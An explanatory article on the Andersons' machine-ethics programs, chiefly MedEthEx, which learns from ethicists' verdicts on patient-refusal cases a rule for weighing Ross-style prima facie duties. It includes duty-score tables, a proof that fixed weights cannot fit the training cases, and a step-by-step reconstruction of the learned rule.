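# Prima facie duty systems for medical and eldercare decisions

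## Prima facie duties and the problem of conflict between them

A prima facie duty is an obligation that holds unless a stronger obligation overrides it in the case at hand. Promises are the standard example. People ought to keep them, but few would blame someone for missing a lunch appointment to help at a road accident. From about 2004, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, built a series of computer programs that weigh such duties against one another. Most of the programs concern medicine and the care of elderly people. One advises a health worker whose patient has refused treatment. Another decides when to remind a patient to take a medicine and when a refusal is serious enough to report to a doctor.

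The Andersons call their field machine ethics, the effort to make machines themselves behave in ethically acceptable ways. A program that does this needs an ethical theory precise enough to compute with. If the theory has several duties, two of them can support opposite actions, and the program must still pick one. The philosopher who introduced the term "prima facie duty" believed that no general principle could settle such conflicts, but the Andersons believed that a computer could learn one, at least for a narrow class of medical cases.

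### From one principle to several

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) started with a theory that has only one duty. Hedonistic act utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham thought of as moral arithmetic, holds that the right action is the one that will probably bring the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. This theory is easy to turn into a program, and *An Approach to Computing Ethics* describes the one they wrote, JEREMY. The user names each person an action affects and roughly estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result will be for them, on a five-point scale from 2 to –2, and how likely it is, which JEREMY converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. An action that is somewhat likely to please one person greatly, and very likely to annoy another a little, scores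 (2 × 0.5) + (–1 × 0.8), or 0.2.

A machine can follow hedonistic act utilitarianism at least as well as a person can, since it calculates strictly and impartially. Anderson and colleagues hold that a theory of how to act should be consistent, never classifying the same action as both right and wrong; complete, giving an answer in every dilemma; practical, so that people can follow it; and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. The utilitarian theory is consistent and complete, and a simplified version is practical enough to run. But it conflicts with those intuitions because it would permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

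Immanuel Kant's ethics tells people to act only in ways that they could will everyone to act. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), grant that a theory like Kant's can protect rights and justice, but think it can be criticized for ignoring consequences. They wanted a theory that accounts for all three. The later programs kept one part of JEREMY. Their score for how far an action satisfies or violates a duty still combines how intense the effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects into one number.

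### Ross's seven duties

The theory of prima facie duties comes from W. D. Ross (1877–1971), an Oxford philosopher and a leading scholar of Aristotle. In "What Makes Right Acts Right?", a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) tried to describe what people think when they face a moral choice. In his account, they accept neither Kant's view that duties such as truth-telling have no exceptions nor G. E. Moore's view that the only duty is to produce the most good. Suppose that keeping a promise to one man would do him 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do 1,001 units of good for somebody else. Ross doubted that anyone would consider the extra unit a reason to break the promise, though a much larger difference might be one.

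Ross therefore proposed several independent duties, without claiming that the list was complete:

- **Fidelity:** keep promises, including the implicit promise to tell the truth.
- **Reparation:** make up for wrongs one has done.
- **Gratitude:** return the services of others.
- **Justice:** work for a distribution of happiness that matches what people deserve.
- **Beneficence:** make other people's condition better.
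- **Self-improvement:** improve one's own virtue and intelligence.
- **Nonmaleficence:** do not injure others.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross later reduced his seven duties to five by folding justice and self-improvement into a general duty to produce as much good as possible. He also gave the duties different weights. The duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them, which is why hardly anyone would kill one person to keep another alive. Duties to keep promises, make reparations and repay debts of gratitude also tend to outweigh the general duty to do good.

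Ross disliked the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas a prima facie duty is a real feature of the situation. When someone breaks a promise in order to help accident victims, the promise still counts, but the duty to help outweighs it. Ross used the term "duty proper" for what the person ought to do all things considered, which is the act with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

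Ross thought that people find that balance by studying the situation as fully as they can and then forming an opinion. He held that the general duties are self-evident to a mature mind, like the axioms of geometry, but that a verdict on a particular act is never certain and does not follow logically from them. He compared it to judging a poem, where a reader may find some qualities beautiful and others not, but cannot deduce from these how beautiful the whole poem is. Ross assumed that good comes in definite amounts, but doubted that anyone could measure them exactly. He called this sense of one's particular duty "highly fallible" but "the only guide we have", in a passage that also appears in the University of Colorado lecture notes *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties*.

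The Andersons found that unsatisfactory and give an everyday example of why. Someone has promised to clean out the gutters on their elderly parents' house today. A friend calls to say that her car has broken down and she needs a ride, and mentions that they owe her a favor. Fidelity favors helping the parents, gratitude favors helping the friend, and beneficence favors helping both. The road accident was an easy case, but sensible people may disagree about this one or have no intuition about it at all. People can also be tempted to favor whichever duty is convenient, and a machine has no intuition to consult.

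Anderson and colleagues go further and argue that, without a decision procedure, Ross's theory could fail all four of their tests. The charge of inconsistency looks overstated, because a prima facie duty only counts toward an act's being right, and two considerations can count in opposite directions without contradiction. The objection that the theory leaves people without an answer is much harder to rebut. The political philosopher John Rawls raised it in 1971, when he called an intuitionist account of justice "but half a conception" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

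Ross had a reason for not giving a rule to settle conflicts between duties. He held that no act is right just because it fits some general description, since its rightness depends on its whole nature. If so, a rule that picks the right act by scoring a few duties can at best be a useful approximation. The Andersons hoped to find an objective principle instead, and they looked for it in a field where ethicists already agreed about many cases.

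### Four principles for medicine

Beauchamp and Childress gave medicine its own, shorter list in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), which set out four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. The two had lectured together on a bioethics course at Georgetown University in the mid-1970s. Beauchamp leaned toward judging acts by their consequences, while Childress, influenced by Ross, leaned toward rules of duty. They still agreed on the four principles, and Shea (2020), in *Forty Years of the Four Principles*, calls the result probably the most popular framework in biomedical ethics.

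Beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice are all on Ross's list. The Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from the same years, had treated not harming as part of beneficence. Like Ross, Beauchamp and Childress kept the two separate because they held that duties not to injure are "more stringent than our duties to benefit others", in a passage quoted in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*. In the Andersons' programs, nonmaleficence also covers preventing harm to the patient, so a doctor who accepts a patient's refusal and leaves a curable infection untreated has violated it to some degree. In Ross's terms, that looks more like a failure of beneficence.

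The added principle, respect for autonomy, is the duty not to interfere with a patient's informed and free decision. It reflects medicine's move away from the paternalism of earlier generations. All four principles are prima facie, with no order of priority fixed in advance. Beauchamp and Childress complain that critics keep reading autonomy as overriding the other three, and they cite forcible quarantine as a case where public health can override it.

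When principles conflict, Beauchamp and Childress recommend specification, which means giving a broad principle more definite content, and balancing, which means judging the principles' relative weight. Shea finds their account of balancing promising but incomplete. Which principle should take priority depends on how important the goods and evils at stake are. Their framework has no theory of that importance, and Ross's longer list of duties has much the same gap.

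### The refusal dilemma

The Andersons took one recurring problem from this field. A health worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. The health worker cannot force the treatment on the patient, but must decide whether to accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Trying again unnecessarily shows too little respect for the patient's autonomy, but accepting the refusal at once may abandon someone who has misunderstood the situation or is too frightened to think about it.

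Much depends on whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues require that it be based on sufficient understanding of the medical situation and of what will probably happen without treatment. The patient must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, or values that will probably change over time. The last of these is surely the hardest to apply, because a health worker has to predict what the patient will care about later. The Andersons' later descriptions add that the decision must be intentional.

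The Andersons' full autonomy is probably close to what Beauchamp and Childress call substantial autonomy, since the Andersons use "sufficient" and "sufficiently" throughout their conditions. In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter from a later edition of their book, Beauchamp and Childress use nearly the same conditions but remark that people's actions are "rarely, if ever, fully autonomous". They require only a substantial degree of understanding and of freedom from control, and someone has to set a cutoff that suits the decision at hand. If patients had to be fully autonomous in the literal sense, health workers would have grounds to challenge almost every refusal. Religious conviction does not by itself make a choice less autonomous. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on the authority of that tradition can be choosing autonomously, because accepting an authority can itself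 be a free choice.

The dilemma suited a first attempt because it offers two actions and involves three of the four duties, leaving out the fair distribution of care. Anderson and colleagues also had practical reasons for starting with biomedicine. Four duties are easier to manage than seven, one team member had a background in the field, and health workers usually have the information they need to judge how much is at stake. New treatments and an aging population were also making the need for ethical advice more urgent.

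Agreement among experts matters most for a program that learns from them. Doctors, nurses, insurers and hospital ethics boards have had to settle real cases, and Anderson and Anderson think the resulting discussion has produced more consensus than there is in other branches of ethics. For refusals, they relied on a 1989 discussion by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. They assumed, without measuring it, that bioethicists in general would give the same verdicts.

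### Rawls's method

The Andersons turned to Rawls for the missing decision procedure. His 1951 paper "Outline for a Decision Procedure for Ethics" describes a method he later named reflective equilibrium. It starts from particular cases in which the right answer seems clear. One generalizes from them to a principle, tests the principle on further cases, and revises it wherever it gives the wrong answer, until the principle and the judgments about the cases agree.

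Suppose the first few refusals suggest the principle "accept whatever a competent adult decides". Then a patient turns down a life-saving drug because of a false rumor, and the ethicists want the doctor to try again. The principle now has to account for whether the patient understands the choice. If the next patient believes a similar rumor about a drug that would barely help, and the ethicists let that refusal stand, the principle also has to account for how much is at stake.

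This way of working has precedents in the older theories. Ross thought that people first see that particular acts are right and then reach the general duties by reflecting on those acts. He treated the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics. In their 1976 proposal to their publisher, Beauchamp and Childress promised to use principles to resolve cases and to test the principles against cases.

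The Andersons used a machine-learning program to find a principle that fits ethicists' verdicts on cases, then tested it on further cases. Their procedure is narrower than Rawls's mature method, in which a well-supported principle can also lead people to give up a verdict. In the 2006 version, the ethicists' verdicts are fixed and only the principle can change, so the principle can be no sounder than the verdicts. Philosophers have since disputed whether expert intuitions deserve that much trust. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the system can learn a principle only to the extent that the experts agree. When they disagree, a program that only gives advice can return the decision to its user.

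### The systems in order

That was one reason for building an adviser first. The Andersons also expected the public to accept advice from a machine more readily than actions taken by one, and a human user could supply facts that a machine would struggle to gather. The later systems act on their own. The dates refer to early publications or demonstrations.

- **MedEthEx (2006):** a program that advises health workers on the refusal dilemma. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *MedEthEx*, presented the prototype.
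- **EthEl (2007):** an eldercare program that decides when to remind a patient to take a medicine and when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor, of a refusal.
- **The Nao robot (2010):** a small commercial humanoid robot that carried out EthEl's task of reminding and notifying.
- **GenEth (2014):** a program that works out duties and decision principles in dialogue with an ethicist, without a list of duties fixed beforehand.
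- **The simulated care robot (2017):** a virtual eldercare robot, built with the roboticist Vincent Berenz, that uses a learned principle to choose among all its actions, including when to recharge.

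## How duties were scored, and why fixed weights failed

MedEthEx works entirely from six whole numbers, three for accepting a patient's refusal and three for trying again. Each number is a duty value, which records how far one action satisfies or violates one duty. People must account for everything else about the patient when they choose these values, before the program starts, so its results depend a good deal on their choices. Those choices also affect whether the program needed logical rules or could have used simple weights instead.

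### The scale

The scale has five steps. A serious violation of a duty scores –2, a less serious one scores –1, and an action that neither satisfies nor violates the duty scores 0. Minimal satisfaction scores +1 and maximal satisfaction scores +2. An ethicist training the program chooses from descriptions ranging from "very violated" to "very satisfied" instead of entering numbers. Anderson and colleagues gave each value a specific meaning for the refusal dilemma.

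| Value | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | This action will probably prevent severe harm to the patient | This action will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly | The health worker does as the patient wishes and believes the decision is fully autonomous |
| +1 | This action will probably prevent some harm | This action will probably improve it somewhat | The health worker does as the patient wishes but believes the decision is not fully autonomous |
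| 0 | This action will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | Not used |
| –1 | This action will probably cause some harm that was preventable | The other action would probably have improved it somewhat | The health worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
| –2 | This action will probably cause severe harm that was preventable | The other action would probably have improved it significantly | Not used |

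In this dilemma, autonomy is never scored 0, because it is always involved, or –2, because the health worker never forces treatment on anyone.

For the other two duties, the two actions get opposite scores. If trying again gets +2 for preventing a severe harm, accepting gets –2 for allowing that harm. The scores therefore distinguish three levels of harm at stake (none, some or severe) and three levels of benefit.

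The scores also treat trying again as if it were the treatment itself. Another conversation prevents harm only if the patient then agrees to the treatment, and many will not, so the scores overrate trying again, especially with patients whose minds are firmly made up.

### Four refusals

Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four cases.

In the first case, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic is almost certain to cure it, but he refuses because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The health worker should accept his refusal because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body, over which he should have control.

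The second patient has a virus that must run its course. A medication could relieve some of the symptoms, but he refuses it because he has heard false rumors that it is unsafe, which makes his decision less than fully autonomous. The doctor should accept the refusal anyway, since the medication would do too little good to justify trying again to change his mind.

The third patient has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he no longer has cancer. The doctor should try again to persuade him, because the patient will die sooner without the treatment and may come to regret refusing it.

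The fourth patient has a very large noncancerous growth on his face. People have repeatedly rejected him because of it, and his career and social life have suffered. Simple, safe surgery would remove the growth, but he refuses because he believes being an outcast is his lot in life. The doctor thinks this resignation comes from depression and that surgery could transform his life. The doctor should try again to persuade him.

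The table gives the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Accept minus try again | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, religious refusal | +2, +2, –1 | –2, –2, +2 | –4, –4, +3 | Accept |
| Virus, false rumor | 0, +1, –1 | 0, –1, +1 | 0, –2, +2 | Accept |
| Cancer, denial | +1, +1, –1 | –1, –1, +1 | –2, –2, +2 | Try again |
| Facial growth, depression | 0, +2, –1 | 0, –2, +1 | 0, –4, +2 | Try again |

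The fourth column holds the duty differentials, each of which is one action's value for a duty minus the other's. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, write the differential for a duty d as Δd and say that the action with the higher value is preferable with respect to that duty. In the antibiotic case, autonomy favors accepting the refusal by 3, while nonmaleficence and beneficence each favor trying again by 4. The 2006 article always subtracts the worse action's value from the better one's. Here the order is always accepting minus trying again, so a positive number favors accepting.

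Some of these scores are debatable, and the verdict can depend on them. The virus patient gets 0 for nonmaleficence, so his untreated symptoms count as a missed improvement in his quality of life and not as a harm. Another scorer could reasonably call several days of avoidable fever "some harm", which is –1. With that one change, the doctor should try again under the rule MedEthEx learned. In the cancer case, the same few months count twice, as a harm because the patient dies sooner and as a lost benefit because he could have lived longer. But the damage the growth has done to the fourth patient's life counts only under beneficence.

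### All 18 cases

If each of the three differentials could take any whole value from –4 to 4, there would be 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations. The refusal dilemma produces only 18, because it has three levels of harm, three levels of benefit, and two possibilities for autonomy. The autonomy differential is 3 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and 2 if it is not. Anderson and colleagues describe the four training cases in words and plot the other 14 cases on a graph.

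| Nonmaleficence differential | Beneficence differential | Fully autonomous (+3) | Not fully autonomous (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Accept | Accept |
| 0 | –2 | Accept | Accept (virus) |
| 0 | –4 | Accept | Try again (facial growth) |
| –2 | 0 | Accept | Try again |
| –2 | –2 | Accept | Try again (cancer) |
| –2 | –4 | Accept | Try again |
| –4 | 0 | Accept | Try again |
| –4 | –2 | Accept | Try again |
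| –4 | –4 | Accept (antibiotic) | Try again |

The health worker should accept the refusal in 11 cases and try again in 7. A fully autonomous refusal should always be accepted, no matter how much the patient would lose. Otherwise, the health worker should try again if the refusal could lead to any harm, however small, or if the treatment would significantly improve the patient's life.

The two cases in the top row can hardly arise, since nobody would recommend a treatment that neither prevents harm nor does any good. In half of the 16 realistic cases that remain, all that matters is that the decision is fully autonomous.

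### W.D. and its weights

The obvious way for a program to choose between duties is to give each a fixed weight. The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen had already built a program that did this. They presented it in 2004 and called it W.D., after Ross's initials.

W.D. used Ross's seven duties. For each action, the user entered a value from –2 to 2 for each duty. The program multiplied each value by the weight of its duty, added up the products for each action and recommended the action with the highest total. JEREMY, the utilitarian program, used much the same arithmetic, with people in place of duties and probabilities in place of weights.

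All the weights started at 1. The user could then tell W.D. which action was right, and the program adjusted its weights by a standard method called the least mean squares rule. The rule changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the number that the weight multiplies. For example, if W.D. undervalued an action that kept an important promise, the weight of fidelity would go up. The training verdicts were ones the three developers agreed on.

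By 2006 the team had replaced weights with inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that derives explicit logical rules from examples. Anderson and colleagues explain that nobody knows in advance how duties relate to one another. For instance, if one duty outranks a second, and the second outranks a third, it is unclear whether the first outranks the third. They add that linear weights are not expressive enough to capture these relationships, and cite one of their 2005 papers. The 2006 article does not prove this, but its four training cases are enough to do so. The proof and calculations below are not the Andersons' own, but readers can check them against the two tables of cases.

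### Why no fixed weights fit

Let n, b and a be the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The program accepts a refusal if the weighted sum of the differentials is positive and recommends trying again if it is negative.

In the antibiotic case, accepting has to win, so the weight on autonomy's side must be greater than the weight on the other:

3a > 4n + 4b

In the cancer case, trying again has to win. This requires 2n + 2b > 2a, or more simply:

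n + b > a

Multiplying the second inequality by four gives 4n + 4b > 4a. Together with the first, this means that 3a > 4a, which is only possible if a is negative, so respecting the patient's wishes would count against an action.

The other two cases exclude even that. The virus case requires a > b, and the facial growth case requires 2b > a. Together, these put a between b and 2b, which is possible only if both weights are positive. No weights, positive or negative, give the right answer in all four cases.

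The antibiotic patient has twice as much at stake as the cancer patient on both of the other duties, but his autonomy score is only 1.5 times as high (3 instead of 2). With fixed weights, if the cancer patient's autonomy doesn't outweigh the other duties, the antibiotic patient's doesn't either.

With its starting weights, W.D. would get the cancer and facial growth cases right, score the virus case as a tie, and wrongly recommend trying again in the antibiotic case, by 8 to 3. Further training could not solve this, because any increase in the weight of autonomy large enough to correct the antibiotic case would make W.D. get the cancer case wrong.

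No set of positive weights lets the program get more than 14 of the 18 cases right. One set that reaches 14 is n = 0.35, b = 0.35 and a = 1. With these weights, the program correctly accepts every fully autonomous refusal, but it also accepts four refusals that the health worker ought to question, including those of the cancer patient and the man with the facial growth. A hospital would not want an adviser that made these mistakes, since the dilemma is largely about finding the patients who should get a second conversation.

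### How much depends on the scale

This is a sound proof about the Andersons' numbers, but it does not show that duties cannot have fixed weights. The proof relies on a fully autonomous refusal having a differential of exactly 3 when a less autonomous one has 2. If the first figure were 7 and everything else stayed the same, the weights n = 1.05, b = 0.55 and a = 1 would reproduce all 18 verdicts.

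When the decision is not fully autonomous, autonomy adds 2 to the score for accepting it. A small benefit adds 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 to the opposing score, which is too little to outweigh autonomy. A large benefit adds 2.2 and even a small harm adds 2.1, so either is enough. When the decision is fully autonomous, autonomy adds 7, which exceeds the highest possible opposing score of 4.2 + 2.2 = 6.4, for severe harm together with a large benefit.

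Any figure sufficiently above 6 would work in place of 7. With a at 1 and the lower differential at 2, the verdicts require n to be more than 1 and b to be more than 0.5, so the greatest possible opposing total is always more than 6. A fully autonomous refusal therefore has to count for more than three times as much as one that is not fully autonomous, but on the Andersons' scale it counts for only one and a half times as much.

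Fixed weights can work even with the five original values. If trying again scores –2 when the decision is fully autonomous and –1 when it is not, and accepting scores +2 and 0 respectively, then the differentials for autonomy are 4 and 1. The weights n = 0.55, b = 0.3 and a = 1 then give all 18 verdicts. This scoring uses the two values that the Andersons excluded, but there is some reason for it. Pressing a patient who has made a considered religious decision seems more intrusive than correcting a rumor, and the original scores give both –1.

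The definitions rank a fully autonomous decision above one that is not, and severe harm above some harm, but they give no reason to think that the steps between levels are equal. An ethicist who describes one duty as "very satisfied" and another as "somewhat satisfied" has ranked them without saying that the first is satisfied exactly twice as much. A weighted sum depends on the size of these steps. The rule that MedEthEx learned compares each differential with a threshold, so for these 18 cases only their order matters. A differential of 7 would pass its test for a fully autonomous decision just as 3 does.

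The logical rule has another advantage. In the Andersons' verdicts, nothing outweighs a fully autonomous refusal. A weighted sum can imitate this only because the scale limits how much harm there can be. If the scale gained steps of –3 and +3 for catastrophic harm and very great benefit, the opposing total could reach 6 × 1.05 + 6 × 0.55 = 9.6, and the program would again question fully autonomous refusals unless someone raised the 7. A rule that accepts all such refusals would need no change. So the Andersons had good reasons to prefer rules, but "linear weights are not expressive enough" is too strong as a general claim about their 18 cases.

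Weights also do not have to be fixed. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, describes a model from moral philosophy in which reasons for and against an action go into the two pans of a balance scale. Each reason has a default weight, which other facts about the situation can change. An amplifier increases the weight, an attenuator reduces it and an undercutter cancels it. In the paper's example, a man has promised his mother that he will eat a piece of cake, but his niece is there and hungry. The promise is a reason to eat the cake, with a default weight of 2, and the niece's hunger is a reason to give it to her, with a default weight of 3.

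In the refusal dilemma, the patient's refusal would be a reason to accept the decision, and a false rumor or a state of denial would be an attenuator. If the refusal had a default weight of 7 and misunderstanding reduced it to 2, the arithmetic would be the same as before. This seems to describe what the ethicists are doing more naturally than a scale on which full autonomy is worth one extra point. Alcaraz and colleagues think Ross's theory can plausibly do without amplifiers and attenuators. They also call the Andersons' approach perhaps the closest to their own, although they estimate weights from decided cases, whereas the Andersons learned rules.

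### What one number leaves out

Each duty value merges intensity, duration and the number of people affected, so neither rules nor weights can use these factors separately. Anderson and colleagues write that they have "initially combined" the factors, which suggests that they saw this as a simplification to revisit.

Two patients might refuse treatment, one facing a week of bad pain and the other a mild ache for ten years. An ethicist might want to press the second patient harder, because ten years is a long time to live with the result of a misunderstanding, or might think the first needs help more urgently. But a health worker might score the harm of accepting either refusal as –1, and if the other scores also match, the program must treat the two patients identically.

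Probability has also become hard to express. JEREMY asked for the likelihood of each effect separately and multiplied by it, whereas the definitions of the duty values only include the word "likely". Suppose a drug lowers a patient's risk of a fatal stroke from 10 percent to 5 percent. A stroke is unlikely with or without the drug, so the definitions, read literally, score the drug 0, the same as a treatment that prevents nothing. A sensible health worker would probably choose +1 or +2 instead, but two such workers might choose differently. Under the Andersons' rule, any score above 0 is enough to make the doctor try again with a patient whose decision is not fully autonomous.

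The definitions mention only harm to the patient, so the number of people affected has no effect on the scores in this dilemma. Suppose that the man who refuses the antibiotic has contagious tuberculosis. His scores are still –4, –4 and +3, and the advice is still to accept his refusal. Beauchamp and Childress think that public health can justify forcible quarantine, so they would surely consider the risk to the people he lives with.

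The later program GenEth has a partial remedy. Anderson and Anderson do not fix its duties or range of values in advance. If an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction. Assuming both verdicts are right, the cases must differ in kind or in degree. A difference in kind requires a new duty, which in the tuberculosis case could be a duty to protect other people from infection. A difference in degree requires a wider range of values, so that one of the two harms can be scored –3, for example.

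Widening the range only helps after somebody has thought of a pair of cases that exposes the problem. Each duty also still gets only one number. Whoever scores a patient with ten years of mild pain must decide whether that is worse than a week of severe pain, and the program has no rule for that decision.

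## How MedEthEx learned a rule from ethicists' verdicts

MedEthEx's developers gave it four of the 18 cases in the table of verdicts, the ones they had described in words. From these it derived a rule that also gives the ethicists' answer in the other 14. Anderson and colleagues took this as support for their whole approach to computing ethics, but most of the 14 cases were easy, which weakens that support.

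### Learning rules from examples

Inductive logic programming starts from examples marked true or false and searches for rules that would produce them, whereas deduction starts from rules and works out what follows. Cropper and Dumančić (2020) illustrate this with four people in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*. Alice builds lego for a living, enjoys lego and is happy. Bob builds lego but doesn't enjoy it, Claire is an estate agent who enjoys lego, and Dave is an estate agent who doesn't. All three are unhappy. For a program learning what makes people happy, Alice is a positive example and the others are negative examples.

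The rule "Lego builders are happy" fails because it also covers Bob, and "estate agents are happy" fails because it leaves out Alice. "Lego builders who enjoy lego are happy" covers only Alice. In this field, a rule is complete if it covers every positive example and consistent if it covers no negative one. These meanings are narrower than those in the Andersons' tests for an ethical theory.

MedEthEx had to learn a relation between two actions, supersedes(Action1, Action2), which is true when the first action is ethically preferable to the second. In the case of the man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, supersedes(Accept, Try Again) is true and supersedes(Try Again, Accept) is false. Each verdict therefore gave the program a positive example and, with the actions swapped, a negative one, for a total of eight examples from four verdicts. Swapping the actions reverses the sign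 of every duty differential, so the antibiotic case gives –4 for nonmaleficence, –4 for beneficence and +3 for autonomy as a positive example, and +4, +4, –3 as a negative one.

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) explains that inductive logic programming suits this kind of work because it needs only a few agreed examples, which are scarce in ethics, and produces rules that people can read, analyze and adjust. The rule MedEthEx learned has no weights and does not add up duties. The article describes MedEthEx as computing a weighted sum of duties, but that description fits the earlier program W.D.

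The refusal dilemma did not really need a method as powerful as inductive logic programming. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which presents a logic-programming tool for modeling, explaining and learning legal decisions, quotes the traditional argument that inductive logic programming can represent more complex knowledge than other kinds of machine learning and can use a large body of background knowledge. But each of MedEthEx's examples is only three numbers, and its rule only compares each number with a threshold. A simple decision tree could give the same 18 verdicts by checking whether the refusal is fully autonomous, then whether any harm is at stake, then whether a large benefit is. However, the Andersons could not be sure beforehand that the relationships between duties would be so simple.

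### From one clause to four

Each clause of the rule sets a lower bound for each of the three differentials. One action supersedes another if their differentials meet all three bounds of at least one clause. A bound of –4 has no effect, since a differential cannot be lower than that.

The program begins with a single clause whose bounds are all –4. Under this clause every action supersedes every other, so accepting and trying again are each better than the other. The clause covers all the positive examples but also all the negative ones, so the program has to narrow it.

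The 2006 article gives only the final clauses, but Anderson and colleagues explain that the program learns the least specific rule that fits the cases so far, so the intermediate steps can be reconstructed. The reconstruction below raises a bound only when a negative example requires it, and only as far as necessary. It ends with exactly the published clauses.

1. **Antibiotic, religious refusal (accept).** The negative example is +4, +4, –3. It has the highest possible values for nonmaleficence and beneficence, so no bound on either of those duties can exclude it. The program has to raise the autonomy bound from –4 to –2.
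2. **Virus, false rumor (accept).** The negative example is 0, +2, –2, which still meets an autonomy bound of –2. The bound goes up to –1. At this stage the rule accepts every refusal, whatever the reason for it.
3. **Cancer, denial (try again).** The positive example is +2, +2, –2 and the negative one is –2, –2, +2. The clause covers the wrong one of the two, and a single clause can no longer fit all the cases. The program raises the autonomy bound to 3, which keeps the antibiotic case but loses the virus case. The virus case therefore gets a clause of its own, with a nonmaleficence bound of –1 to exclude the new negative example. A third clause covers the cancer case.
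4. **Facial growth, depression (try again).** The negative example, 0, –4, +2, meets the clause for the virus case, so the beneficence bound in that clause rises from –4 to –3. A fourth clause covers the new positive example.

The table shows the result. The last column gives the number of untrained cases that each clause covers but the clauses above it do not.

| Clause | Nonmaleficence at least | Beneficence at least | Autonomy at least | Effect in the refusal dilemma | Training case | Untrained cases added |
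|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | –4 | –4 | 3 | Accept any fully autonomous refusal | Antibiotic | 8 |
| 2 | –1 | –3 | –1 | Accept if no harm and at most a small benefit is at stake | Virus | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | –4 | –2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and any harm is at stake | Cancer | 5 |
| 4 | –4 | 3 | –2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and a large benefit is at stake | Facial growth | 0 |

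The four training cases and the 14 others make 18. Clause 4 also covers two cases in which both harm and a large benefit are at stake, but clause 3 already covers those.

As Anderson and colleagues state the rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence.

No rule of this form could have fewer than four clauses. For example, a clause loose enough to cover both the cancer case and the facial growth case would also cover 0, +2, –2, which is the virus case with its actions swapped. Every other pair of training cases has the same problem. Since each clause grows out of one training case, the program needed at least four cases to produce the rule. The cases also had to be suitable, because the program could not have learned when to try again from four fully autonomous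 refusals.

### The advisor

Health workers can use MedEthEx without knowing anything about differentials. They answer questions about the patient, and the program works out the duty values from their answers. It uses a finite-state automaton for each duty, a kind of flowchart in which each answer leads to another question, a request for more information or a final value. The developers used ethicists' knowledge of the dilemma to design these paths.

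For autonomy, the questions cover the patient's understanding, outside pressure and inner constraints. If the patient doesn't fully understand the decision, or if pressure or constraints compromise it, accepting it scores +1 instead of +2. Other questions establish how much harm and benefit are at stake.

The program then subtracts one action's values from the other's and checks the result against the four clauses. It shows the health worker the preferable action and a justification, which is easy to give because the clause that decides a case also identifies the considerations that mattered. If clause 3 applies, the reasons for trying again are that the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and that some harm is at stake. A doctor who disagrees with the advice can see which of those two judgments to reconsider.

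In an example from Anderson and Anderson that was not among the four training cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would probably prevent complications, but they are unlikely to be severe, and he understands what refusing means. Accepting his decision scores –1, –1, +2 and trying again to change his mind scores +1, +1, –1, so the differentials for accepting are –2, –2, +3. These meet clause 1, which requires only an autonomy differential of at least 3. The differentials for trying again are +2, +2, –3, which meet none of the four clauses because each requires an autonomy differential above –3. The advice is therefore to accept the refusal, and the Andersons report that medical ethicists would agree.

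If the health worker instead suspects the man's family of pressuring him, accepting scores +1 for autonomy, and the differentials become –2, –2, +2. These are the same as for the cancer patient who denied his illness, so the advice changes to trying again. The advice depends on whether the man is refusing for his own reasons or to please his family, and the health worker has to settle that. MedEthEx can usefully remind a busy doctor to ask about family pressure, but it cannot check whether the answer is right.

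### The 14 untrained cases

Twelve of the 14 untrained cases follow from the training cases by a simple inference. If an action is right in one case, it is also right in any other case where each duty favors it at least as much. Anderson and colleagues call this common sense. If the antibiotic patient's refusal should stand even though he will probably die, then an equally autonomous refusal should stand when less is at stake. The antibiotic case settles eight cases this way, including the example with milder complications, the virus case settles one more, and the cancer case settles three.

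In the other two cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm without otherwise improving the patient's quality of life. The harm is severe in one case and less serious in the other. The training cases don't settle either one. MedEthEx recommends trying again in both because clause 3 puts no limit on beneficence, and it lacks a limit only because no negative example forced the program to add one. These recommendations matched the ethicists' verdicts, but Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the space their clauses cover is speculative and that their program tends to restrict as few duties as possible.

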